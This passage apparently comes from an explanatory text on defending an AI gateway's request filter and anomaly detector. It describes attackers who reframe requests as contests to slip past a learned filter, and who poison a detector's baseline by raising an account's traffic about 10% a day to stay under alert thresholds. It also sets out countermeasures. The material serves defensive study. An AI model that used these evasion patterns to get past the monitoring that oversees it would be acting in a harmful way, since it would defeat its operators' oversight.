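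| Form of the request | Legitimate requests | Attacks before the filter | Attacks after attackers adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 20 | 80 | 0 |
| Framed as a contest | 95 | 5 | 85 |

A filter trained on the original traffic blocks the open form, because 80% of those requests are attacks. It would stop 80 of 85 attacks if the attackers didn't react. Once they switch to the contest story, the filter stops no attacks and still blocks 20 legitimate requests. A designer who anticipates the switch can calculate that attacks will make up 47% of the contest requests, up from 5% in the old data.

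Blocking only the contest form would send the attackers back to the open form. Blocking both would stop all 85 attacks but also all 115 legitimate requests. The company would do better to find information outside the text, such as whether the employee belongs to the security team.

In Dalvi and colleagues' experiments on spam, a filter that anticipated the spammer's best response did much better than one trained in the usual way. The analysis assumed that each side knew the other's methods and how much effort they took. A gateway operator usually has to guess which disguises are easy for attackers, and a language model can make rewording very easy.

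Repeated updates also tend to increase wrongful blocks, because operators add rules more readily than they remove them. If each rule wrongly blocks a different 0.02% of legitimate requests, 50 rules block 1%. But removing old rules lets attackers reuse old methods. One compromise is to give each rule an expiry date, after which it moves to log-only mode, where it blocks nobody but still shows whether the old attack has returned.

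### Attackers who shift the baseline

An anomaly detector needs updates too, because its model of normal traffic goes out of date. If it learns from recent traffic automatically, an attacker can influence what it learns (baseline poisoning).

In *ANTIDOTE*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) studied how an attacker could corrupt the training of a detector that monitored traffic volumes on large computer networks. The attacker added traffic while the detector was learning, so that the detector would later accept an attack as normal variation. In one strategy, the attacker increased the added traffic gradually over several weeks, so that no period stood out from the one before. Moderate amounts of added traffic substantially raised the attacker's chance of escaping detection.

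The same could happen at an AI gateway. Suppose the gateway flags an account when its daily requests exceed the average of the previous seven days by more than 50%. An intruder takes over an account that normally sends 100 requests a day. Jumping to 200 would trigger an alert, but increasing the number by 10% a day would not, because each day's total would be at most 44% above the average of the previous seven days. After 30 days, the account would be sending about 1,745 requests a day.

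An attacker could shift content in the same way, for example by slowly increasing the share of questions about break-ins until the detector treats them as part of the employee's job. Filtering out flagged requests before retraining doesn't prevent this, since none of the requests triggers a flag.

Rubinstein and colleagues reduced the effect with robust statistics, which limit how far a small share of unusual data can move the result. The median is a simple example. If one account in 100 multiplies its traffic by 17, the average across all accounts rises by 16%, but the median barely moves. These methods protect a baseline shared by many accounts better than one based on a single account, where the intruder may supply all the recent data.

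The operator can also compare a single account's volume with an older period. If the gateway flags any account that sends more than three times its volume from three months earlier, the intruder in the example triggers an alert on day 12, at about 314 requests. An employee whose new job involves more AI use would also trigger it, so someone has to find out the reason for the increase before the gateway accepts the new level as normal.
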